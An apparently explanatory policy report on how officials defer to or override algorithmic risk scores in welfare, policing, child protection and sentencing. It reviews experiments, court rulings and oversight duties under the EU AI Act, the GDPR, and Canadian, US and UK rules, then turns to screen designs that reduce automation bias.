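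The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typically Dutch surname, and for others the surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent in the second experiment, 12.3% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

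This is the best-known finding of the three experiments, but it is fragile. It is significant at the 0.05 level only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers justify by having predicted the direction in advance. On the usual two-sided test, p is 0.083. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). The gap was smaller among those who thought the score came from an algorithm (11.6% against 10.6%). The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance, but the experiment gives little reason to think that people follow an *algorithm* selectively.

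The pattern reversed in the third experiment, where civil servants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 5.0% of cases when she had the Moroccan name and in 8.3% when she had a Dutch one.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to flag benefit claims for checks, and it had wrongly accused large numbers of families of fraud, many of them with a migration background. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, a few weeks before the survey went out. In their view, the scandal had made officials wary of algorithms and of treating minorities unfairly.

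The first half of that explanation has some support. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. The reluctance to follow the algorithm largely disappeared among the 498 who said they hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms. In this group, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Nobody ran the experiment with civil servants before the scandal, so the explanation remains untested.

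The researchers consider two rival explanations, that professional training had made officials less prejudiced and that officials gave the answers they thought they should. They find both less convincing, but the second is hard to dismiss because the invitations came from a panel linked to the government.

### Judges in Virginia

Unlike the Dutch participants, who had nothing at stake, judges in Virginia were sentencing real people. The state gives judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, such as theft and drug offences, and recommends alternatives to prison for those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that using the scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-risk people and shorter ones to low-risk people. But judges often departed from the recommendations, and the researchers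 detected no fall in imprisonment or reoffending.

Many judges systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, but many judges regard it as a reason for mercy. Whether that counts as under-reliance depends on the purpose of sentencing. A judge can accept the score's estimate of the risk and still think a 19-year-old should not go to prison.

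### What separates high deference from low

VioGén officers and Douglas County teams differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify a cause. Their figures also measure different things, since the European rates show how often officials depart from a result, while the American studies measure whether scores change decisions. Several explanations fit the contrast, but only one has been properly tested.

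Dutch experiments tested whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine. They assigned the source of the advice at random and found that people did not defer more when it came from an algorithm, at least when the evidence against the advice was in plain view.

A more promising explanation is that officials depart from a score more often when they know more that it leaves out. The child-protection teams had a new report that the model had not seen, and they constantly used it to justify disagreeing with the score. A VioGén officer has already entered much of what they know about the case, so the risk level summarizes their own answers and leaves them less to add. Grimon and Mills also credit the teams' extra information for the good results in their trial. But no study here gave some officials more information than others and compared how often they followed the score.

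Officials may also follow a result more often when it comes with a set response. A VioGén level brings a set of police measures and a Polish profile brought a set of services, so an official who did nothing was accepting the computer's choice. A score of 12 out of 20 has no set response, so the team has to decide what to do. The jump in investigations at the red category only hints that officials follow stronger signals more often.

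Working in a group could also help. Haim and Vaithianathan think that automation bias is less of a worry where a team discusses every report, and Grimon and Mills found that the score did more to reduce disparities between groups of children when larger teams used it. Team size was not random, however. The Colorado teams also heard or discussed the report before they looked at the score, and these studies can't separate the effect of that order from the effect of team size.

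Officials may also be more likely to follow a score when disagreeing with it is difficult or risky. The Polish report suggests that clerks had little time for each person and feared trouble with their superiors, while judges have secure positions and a long tradition of using their own discretion. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that Douglas County caseworkers might have deferred more if they had expected supervisors to challenge them routinely. In one meeting, a team did worry that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". None of these studies varied how difficult or risky it was for officials to override a score.

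Until someone tests these explanations, an agency should be careful about which evidence it applies to its own officials. An official who works alone, types in the answers and receives a label with a prescribed response is in much the same position as a VioGén officer, and the independence of the Colorado teams is no reason to expect that official to act independently.

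## What the law asks of human oversight, and the objection that people cannot provide it

The laws covered here, from the European Union, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, regulate the conditions for human oversight, such as officials' training and their power to override a score. None of them requires officials to catch a set share of wrong scores. An agency can therefore meet its legal duties without knowing whether its caseworkers over-rely on the score.

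### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The strictest oversight duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply only to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists many of these by use, including tools that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and tools that police use to assess whether someone will reoffend or become a victim of crime. A welfare tool like Smart Check would very probably count as high-risk, but Amsterdam's rental tool probably would not, because the annex doesn't mention housing enforcement.

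The Act divides the duties between a *provider*, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that both definitions include public authorities. A city that builds its own tool, as Amsterdam did, therefore has both sets of duties. If a city buys a tool instead, it depends on the vendor for much of what its caseworkers see on the screen.

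Article 14 is mainly about design. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The system's form must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's own term. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

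People can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of their aid's false directions despite a warning from the experimenters. A provider that put a similar warning on a caseworker's screen could fairly claim to have met this part of Article 14.

The Act is more concrete about the power to override. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", which is hard to reconcile with a tool like VioGén, where officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. The Act requires a second person to check a result only for systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, and even there it allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

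Article 26 covers the agency that uses the tool. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out these duties, among others:

- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it operates.
- Suspend it, and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator, if there is reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.
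- Keep the logs that the system generates for at least six months.
- Tell people that the agency is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

"Authority" may be the most useful word in that list. The Polish clerks could change a profile on the screen, but the report on them suggests they feared trouble with their superiors. An agency that lets caseworkers override a score but questions them only when they do has arguably not given them the authority Article 26 requires.

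The monitoring duty is less helpful because it covers the system, not the staff. An agency could track the model's accuracy every month and never check how often caseworkers accept a wrong score. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. The child-protection tools in Colorado predict removal from home within two years, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months could not compare most scores with what happened to the children.

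Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), legal scholars who examined the Act's treatment of automation bias, call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. The provider must make awareness of this bias possible, but the agency controls many of the likely causes of over-reliance, such as the size of the caseload and the consequences for someone who wrongly overrides a score. Laux and Ruschemeier also see difficulties in enforcing a duty about awareness. An inspector can check whether a screen has an override button, but not whether the person using it is alert.

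### When the duties start, and the weaker duty on AI literacy

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the annex, which include welfare and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

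Agencies have longer to comply if a high-risk system is already in use when the duties start. The duties then apply only once the system's design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A benefits office that introduces a risk score in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 apply.

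Article 4, on *AI literacy*, has applied since 2 February 2025. It requires organisations to ensure what the European Commission calls "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who deal with AI. It covers every AI system, including ones that are not high-risk, so a tool like the one for holiday rentals would fall under it. The Commission leaves enforcement to national authorities.

The European Commission then proposed removing this duty from organisations and having itself and the member states encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament rejected the idea in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the resulting compromise, organisations have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" since 27 July 2026, taking into account what their staff already know and where they use the system. They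 do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the new law's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular, a concern that applies less to a large welfare agency.

In practice, agencies have a great deal of freedom in how they train staff. *AI literacy*, a guide to the amended article from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the law prescribes no particular course or certificate. The regulator still advises organisations to record their training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm. Before the amendment, the European Commission had warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

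Amsterdam's workshop on the opportunities and risks of algorithms would probably satisfy Article 4 as it now stands, but it might not satisfy Article 26, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to have the necessary training. An official who has never learned where a particular score tends to go wrong would have trouble meeting that standard.

### When the score is itself the decision

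Data-protection law has covered automated decisions for longer, and it applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR, in force since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Government agencies will usually need to rely on the last of these exceptions.

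In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting an official at the end of the process. The SCHUFA judgment, CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she wanted to know what the company held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but not the factors or their weights. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

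The judges asked whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. They worked through three conditions:

1. There has to be a decision. The judges read this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
2. It has to rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. It has to affect the person significantly. The German court had found that when someone applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases.

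They concluded that the score is itself the decision when it plays "a determining role" in whether the person gets credit. Otherwise, they reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by separating the scoring from the lending decision. The applicant would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the company that did know would not count as the decision-maker.

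The same could happen in government if a national body calculates a score and a municipality acts on it. Where one agency does both, the judgment applies less directly, because the judges were concerned with a gap between two organisations. But it would be strange to treat a caseworker who nearly always follows a score as a real decision-maker when a bank clerk who does the same is not treated as one.

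The relevant figure is how often an unfavourable score leads to an unfavourable result, and the overall agreement rate can obscure it. Suppose an office scores 1,000 claims and flags 50. Caseworkers reject 20 of the flags and leave the other 950 claims alone. The agreement rate is 98%, which looks like rubber-stamping, but the caseworkers rejected 40% of the flags, so nobody could say that a flag settled the matter. If they had rejected only one flag, the agreement rate would have risen only to 99.9%, but a claimant would have had a strong argument that the score was the decision.

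It is less clear whether selecting someone for investigation affects them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The judgment was about refusing credit, which is a final result, whereas a flagged applicant may still get the benefit. An applicant who has to hand over bank records and receive an unannounced home visit has a good case that the effect is significant, while someone who only gets an extra letter has a weaker one. Police work on crime falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule, so Article 22 would not settle the legal position of a tool like VioGén.

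Where a law authorises fully automated decisions, the safeguards must include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's view and to challenge the result. The judges also describe Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an agency can breach it even if nobody complains.

This could change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a second Omnibus, on data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), a draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped the change. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* still listed the file as a proposal in May 2026.

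### What makes an intervention meaningful

An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 has to show that its officials make a real difference to its decisions. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on this in July 2025. The guidance is not law, but the authority enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands. Its four headings are people, technology and design, process, and governance.

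*People* covers whether the official has the knowledge, time and authority to depart from the score. *Technology and design* covers what the official sees, and *process* covers when a person steps in. *Governance* covers who is responsible for the arrangement and whether anyone checks that it works.

For Smart Check, Amsterdam could have cited measures under each of the first three headings: trained staff, a display meant to discourage over-reliance, and an official who stepped in before any investigation began. Governance seems to have been the weakest point, since there is no published figure for how many flagged applications that official sent back. A regulator would have trouble calling the intervention meaningful without that figure, however good the work instructions were.

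The number of overrides can also be misleading. If an agency's lawyers want more overrides, managers can get them by telling staff to reject more scores. Random overrides would improve the agency's legal position but lead to more wrong decisions. The number is useful only alongside evidence of how many overrides were right.

### Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets requirements according to the stakes. It took effect in April 2019, and federal departments have had to comply since April 2020. It covers tools that assist an official as well as tools that decide alone, so a department can't avoid it by adding a person at the end. The department answers a questionnaire about the planned system, which is used to assign it one of four impact levels, and publishes the result.

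| Impact level | Typical effect on people | Human involvement | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None required |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide without direct human involvement | Documentation on how the system works |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | People take part at defined points and make the final decision | Documentation and completed training courses |
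| IV | Irreversible and permanent | People take part at defined points and make the final decision | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify that staff completed them |

This is more specific than anything in the AI Act. An official can look up the level to see whether a course is compulsory. But the Level IV check is whether staff completed the training, and a caseworker can complete a course every year and still accept every wrong score. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to comply with the new requirements.

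The US rules come from M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement with a written justification.

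Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place and document them, and they are supposed to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet them. The deadline has passed, but that doesn't show that agencies have complied. To check a particular tool, a member of the public can look for it in the inventory of AI uses that each agency must publish every year, then ask for the test results and any waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind states or counties, so it would not have applied to the child-protection teams in Colorado or the judges in Virginia.

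The United Kingdom has moved furthest from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

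Such decisions are now generally lawful in Britain, though tighter limits remain on those that use especially sensitive data such as health records. The agency has to tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and have a human intervene. British agencies have less reason to exaggerate what their officials contribute, because a decision made without an official is usually lawful. But more of the protection now depends on people noticing a mistake and complaining. A benefit claimant who loses money may well complain, but a child whose case never reached a caseworker because of a low score will not.

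### Green's objection

All these rules are based on the assumption that an official with the right training and powers can catch a machine's mistakes. The American researcher Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be able to depart from its advice, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), citing an earlier version of Green's work, notes similar but less specific rules in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa.

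Green makes an empirical and a political objection. The empirical objection is that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow wrong advice, override right advice, and often do no better when they get an explanation of the tool's result. The political objection is that the policies also do harm, because they make a flawed tool look safe. An agency can answer criticism of the tool by pointing to the official who oversees it, and if something goes wrong, the caseworker gets blamed instead of the people who bought or built the tool.

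SCHUFA argued in its defence that its clients made the real decisions, although a bank nearly always refused a loan when the score was low. Because a person was involved, each side could treat the other as responsible.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public would then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

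*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) later provided evidence for the empirical part. In an experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had designed to be fair.

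The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, but their own prejudices still influenced those choices. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

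These were hypothetical decisions by people in the private sector, so the result may not carry over to a welfare office. But there is reason to expect something similar there, because discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and an official who sees one case at a time may have no way to notice it. Each of Smart Check's wrong flags on women could have looked like an ordinary mistake. The city saw the higher rate of wrong flags only when it compared groups, which is a job for the agency rather than the official handling a case.

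### Better duties, or proof before use

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. In the Dutch school-board experiments, most participants rejected a score that conflicted with the written evidence next to it. There is also some evidence that child protection staff catch a share of wrong scores on the job.

Green's proposal doesn't depend on the broad claim, though. It is enough that oversight works in some settings and fails in others, and that an agency can't tell in advance which kind of setting it has. The evidence so far fits that description well, since human oversight includes both a team that discusses a new report for 12 minutes and a clerk who alters one profile in 170.

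Defenders of the existing approach can reply that the duties are too vague, and that lawmakers and regulators should make them more precise. Some of this work is under way. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline on Article 14, and the Dutch guidance covers Article 22 in a similar way. More precise duties would help an agency that wants to comply but doesn't know what "necessary competence" means.

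They would not solve the problem of proving compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with requirements like those in Article 14. An inspector can confirm that a warning exists and that staff attended a course, but this doesn't show whether they catch wrong scores in actual cases. The most useful additional duty would therefore be to measure results by giving caseworkers some cases in which the score is known to be wrong and recording how many they catch.

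Such a duty makes the gap between Green and his critics much smaller. They still disagree about timing and about who has to approve the tool. Under the AI Act, many public bodies will have to assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their plans for human oversight. They won't have to show that those plans work, which Green would require before they start using the tool.

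A practical objection is that an agency can't fully know how its staff will treat a tool they have never used, though it can find out a good deal beforehand. When Amsterdam tested Smart Check on old applications, it could also have given its enforcement officials a sample of those files, including some with labels it knew to be wrong. The city would then have had a first estimate of how many wrong labels the officials caught, before any real applicant depended on them to do so.

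## Deciding who sees the score, when and in what form

Caseworkers cannot defer to a score they never see, so an agency should decide who sees the score before it writes instructions or trains anyone. But hiding an accurate score withholds useful information, and the children in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial seem to have done better when teams could look up the score. The agency also has to decide when in a case the score appears, how much effort it takes to accept it, and what it looks like on the screen.

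### Keeping the score from the investigator

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a child-protection risk score since 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener runs the tool and a supervisor decides whether to order an investigation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), neither the investigator who takes over nor any later caseworker sees the score. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county withheld it to avoid biasing the people who might visit the home.

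Withholding the score from investigators also makes the tool's results easier to interpret. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that 39% of investigations under the first version of the tool led it to open a case, compared with 34% in a year before the tool. Investigators did not know the scores, so they could not have opened more cases simply because the scores were high. Other changes in the county could still account for the rise, and by 2024 the department was calling the effect on case openings inconclusive.

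An Allegheny investigator knows that a supervisor thought the report worth investigating. This reveals little about the score, because supervisors also sent on many low-scoring reports. Under the first version of the tool, they sent on 31% of low-scoring reports and 61% of those with the highest scores. In an office that investigates only what the model flags, hiding the score would achieve very little, because investigators would know that every case they received had been flagged.

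Knowing a case's risk score probably influences how an official investigates it, although the experiments described below test this only on people judging invented cases or doing simple tasks. In Amsterdam, for instance, an official who expected a problem could find one in almost any welfare application.

The county has had doubts about its own rule. In 2019 it wrote that "far too many high-risk cases" still went without services or got the wrong priority, and that it would explore wider use of the score. It considered giving the score to the manager who sets response times and staffing, or to the investigators' supervisors. But it worried that this would give undue weight to one method and reinforce its own past behaviour. Five years later investigators still did not see the score, and the county's current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening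 Tool*, describes it as support for call screeners and supervisors.

Since 2018, Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has used a system to sort visitor visa applications, at first only those from China and India. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system can decide on its own that a simple application is eligible. An officer then checks only security and criminal records before making the final decision. The system sorts the other applications by complexity, and officers assess them in full. The system can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

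The briefing does not say whether officers see how the system sorted a file. They could often guess, because having to assess eligibility suggests that the system didn't approve the file. But IRCC also sends a percentage of the applications the system approved for full human review, to check that it is working properly. If those files aren't marked, an officer can't be sure whether the system approved a particular file.

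### Hiding the flags among random cases

An agency can create the same doubt on purpose. Its software fills most of the investigation slots with high-scoring cases and the rest with cases drawn at random, then shuffles them and removes any sign of how each was chosen. Investigators know that some cases are random but not which ones, so they can no longer treat a file's selection as evidence against the applicant and have to find the evidence in the file.

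The method has limits. If only one file in twenty is random, an investigator who assumes that the model selected all of them will be right 95% of the time. Experienced staff may also recognise which files the model selected, for example because these families nearly always have a long record. Random selection also means that the agency examines people without any particular suspicion. That is easy to defend for a ten-minute look at documents already on file, but very hard for an unannounced home visit. However, a random sample also lets the agency measure how accurate the model is.

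An agency that hides the score from investigators should still be open with the public. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who are refused or face long delays often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case. An agency that mixes in random cases should record how it chose each case and tell the person once the investigation is over. It also can't hide the score from everyone, because the people who oversee a high-risk tool under the EU's AI Act need to see its output to override it.

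### Before or after a first judgement

Officials who see the score can see it either before they form a view or after they record one. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with lay people that tested whether this order matters. In the first, 150 people from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. Participants also saw a "high" or "low" probability of guilt, which they believed came from an AI system. This assessment was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

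Half of the participants saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half judged first and saw the assessment afterwards. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the answer the witnesses supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment.

The advantage did not last. Once the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, against 34.2% in the other group at the same step. That difference could easily be due to chance.

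Few people in either group adopted the system's answer. Of the 150, 25 did, while 67 chose "medium", the only remaining option. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure of something they could have worked out from the witnesses. An agency that counted only how often staff followed a wrong score would miss this kind of harm.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases with clearer witness statements. The system was wrong in three of the cases. Participants now gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, those who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and those who had already seen the wrong assessment put it at 28. The difference again disappeared in the final step. With the system's assessment in front of them, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right.

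An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues' summary, people who made one estimate alone and another after seeing the risk assessment were more accurate than people who saw the assessment at the start or never saw it. The two findings are compatible because Green and Chen's participants saw both good and bad advice, so making a second estimate could help them on average, whereas the drop that Agudo and colleagues found was in cases where the advice was wrong.

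A first judgement can also make people stubborn. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and its accuracy rate of 68%. They changed their minds in only a minority of cases.

In a 2026 face-matching experiment, participants saw the computer's answer only when it contradicted their own. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that people followed the advice less under this arrangement. When the computer was wrong, participants had answered correctly on their own about 74% of the time, and they kept their answer in 84% of those cases. But when the computer was right and they were wrong, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. Overall, they did not perform significantly differently from people who received advice in the usual way.

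The design also missed the other 26% of the cases where the computer was wrong, because the participant had made the same mistake and so nothing appeared on the screen to prompt a second look. An office that sends a case to a second person only when the official and the score disagree would miss the same kind of error.

Participants in these experiments judged invented defendants or compared faces, so the results don't show how order affects a caseworker's real decisions. The Colorado studies don't show this either, because every team with the score considered the report first.

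The experiments do support keeping the first judgement on record, so that a later change is visible and someone can ask what prompted it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the computer should offer a second opinion, and a third party should settle any disagreement. Their results are the best argument for involving a third party, because people who had decided first were no longer reliable after seeing wrong advice.

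Showing the score after the first judgement can be dangerous if the score is delayed. In late 2017 Allegheny County's call screeners, short of staff and facing more calls, began sorting reports into piles by how serious they seemed before running the tool. When they ran it, sometimes a week or two later, some reports in the "likely not serious" pile had high scores. The county found the problem partly by luck and then began monitoring how long each step took. Where a child may be in danger, screeners should see the score within minutes of making their first judgement.

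### Making the score harder to accept

Recording a judgement first is an example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of these functions in an online experiment with 199 lay people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but failed to identify the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

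One forcing design hid the suggestion until the participant clicked a button, another required an initial answer, and the third imposed a 30-second wait. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion immediately, and with having no AI at all. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
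| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance considerably, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who worked without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People caught more of the AI's wrong suggestions but made less use of its correct ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on which kind of error does more harm, and a benefits office that investigates honest claimants may well judge this differently from a child-protection service.

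The gain also depends on the measure. For the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with the forcing designs and 30% with the ordinary ones, a difference that was not significant. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments from 2026, found that performance fell steeply when the advice was wrong, and it cites Buçinca and colleagues in favour of letting people decide first. The Buçinca experiment supports making people pause, but its three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so it gives no reason to prefer an initial answer to a 30-second wait.

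Buçinca and colleagues warn that people liked the most effective designs least, though the dislike was mild. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with the ordinary ones, not a significant difference. However, they found the forcing designs significantly more complex. A caseworker who has to take the extra step forty times a day may become much less patient with it than someone who spent 15 minutes on the experiment.

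People in the study who enjoy mental effort gained more than the others. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got the whole task correct rose from 2% to 11%, while the change for everyone else, from 3% to about 6%, was not significant. The gains were nearly equal for picking the ingredient alone, rising from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% for the rest. The inequality therefore hardly justifies rejecting the method, though it is worth watching how different caseworkers respond.

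Allegheny County does the reverse and makes the score easier to accept. The software preselects "investigate" for most of the highest-scoring reports, and by 2019 supervisors who disagreed had to justify the override in writing. The county found that this produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model". Supervisors accepted the default in only about 61% of cases, partly because many of the children were older and the allegations didn't seem like abuse to the staff. People with a strong reason to disagree can evidently resist a default, at least when their managers tolerate overrides.

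The default for low scores deserves more suspicion, because a supervisor who accepts it leaves the family without an investigation. In 2019 the default applied to scores below 11 in households where every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 the county had extended it to scores up to 12 in households where every child was at least 7.

### Numbers, bands, labels and lists

A percentage such as 27% preserves the most information if the model is well calibrated and the reader knows what the percentage refers to. Allegheny's 1-to-20 score is less clear, because a score of 16 does not mean a 16% risk and because the screen has shown only the highest score among the children in a report. The county displayed the score on a thermometer graphic, which 44% of call screeners found at least somewhat helpful in a 2017 survey. The survey measured their satisfaction and did not test whether the graphic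 improved decisions.

Grouping scores into bands removes meaningless differences between neighbouring scores but creates a large artificial difference at each cut-off. Replacing the score with a label removes even more detail. In Allegheny, supervisors now see "high-risk protocol" instead of a number for reports that meet the county's conditions, so they can't tell an 18 from a 20. Allegheny still displays middling scores as numbers, although caseworkers in Douglas County learned little from such scores.

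Labels are most misleading when the outcome is rare. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2015 report on RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, in which only 18% of the people classified as high risk reoffended. Staff don't see that figure when they use the tool. "High risk" is a fair description if the average prisoner's risk is far lower, but an official could easily read it as "will probably reoffend". A screen that showed "18 of 100 people with this rating reoffended" would be harder to misread, though staff might still pass over it, as the Douglas County teams did with similar percentages.

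A recommendation contains more than a prediction. American judges who use the Public Safety Assessment at bail hearings receive two six-level risk scores and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A formula combines these with local considerations, such as local tolerance for risk, to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) tests the scores, flag and recommendation together in a randomised trial with real judges, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Showing the prediction and the recommendation separately at least lets judges see which one they are rejecting.

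Even a plain score can change what officials think the decision is about. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) raise the concern that officials who see a risk assessment may focus more on reducing risk at the expense of other aims. If a benefits screen shows a fraud score but nothing about hardship, officials are likely to treat fraud as the main question.

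A ranked list does not show how high the risk is, because it has a top hundred even in a month with hardly any fraud. A cut-off score avoids this problem, since the number of flags can fall when fewer claims look suspicious. Britain's welfare department uses one for advance payments of Universal Credit, and staff review the claims that score above it, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. But a cut-off can also flag more claims than staff have time to check.

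Agencies could also show how uncertain a score is. If 20 of 50 past files in a score band contained a real problem, the observed rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 28% and 54%. With 200 of 500, the range narrows to 36–44%. An official who sees the wider range has reason to rely less on the band.

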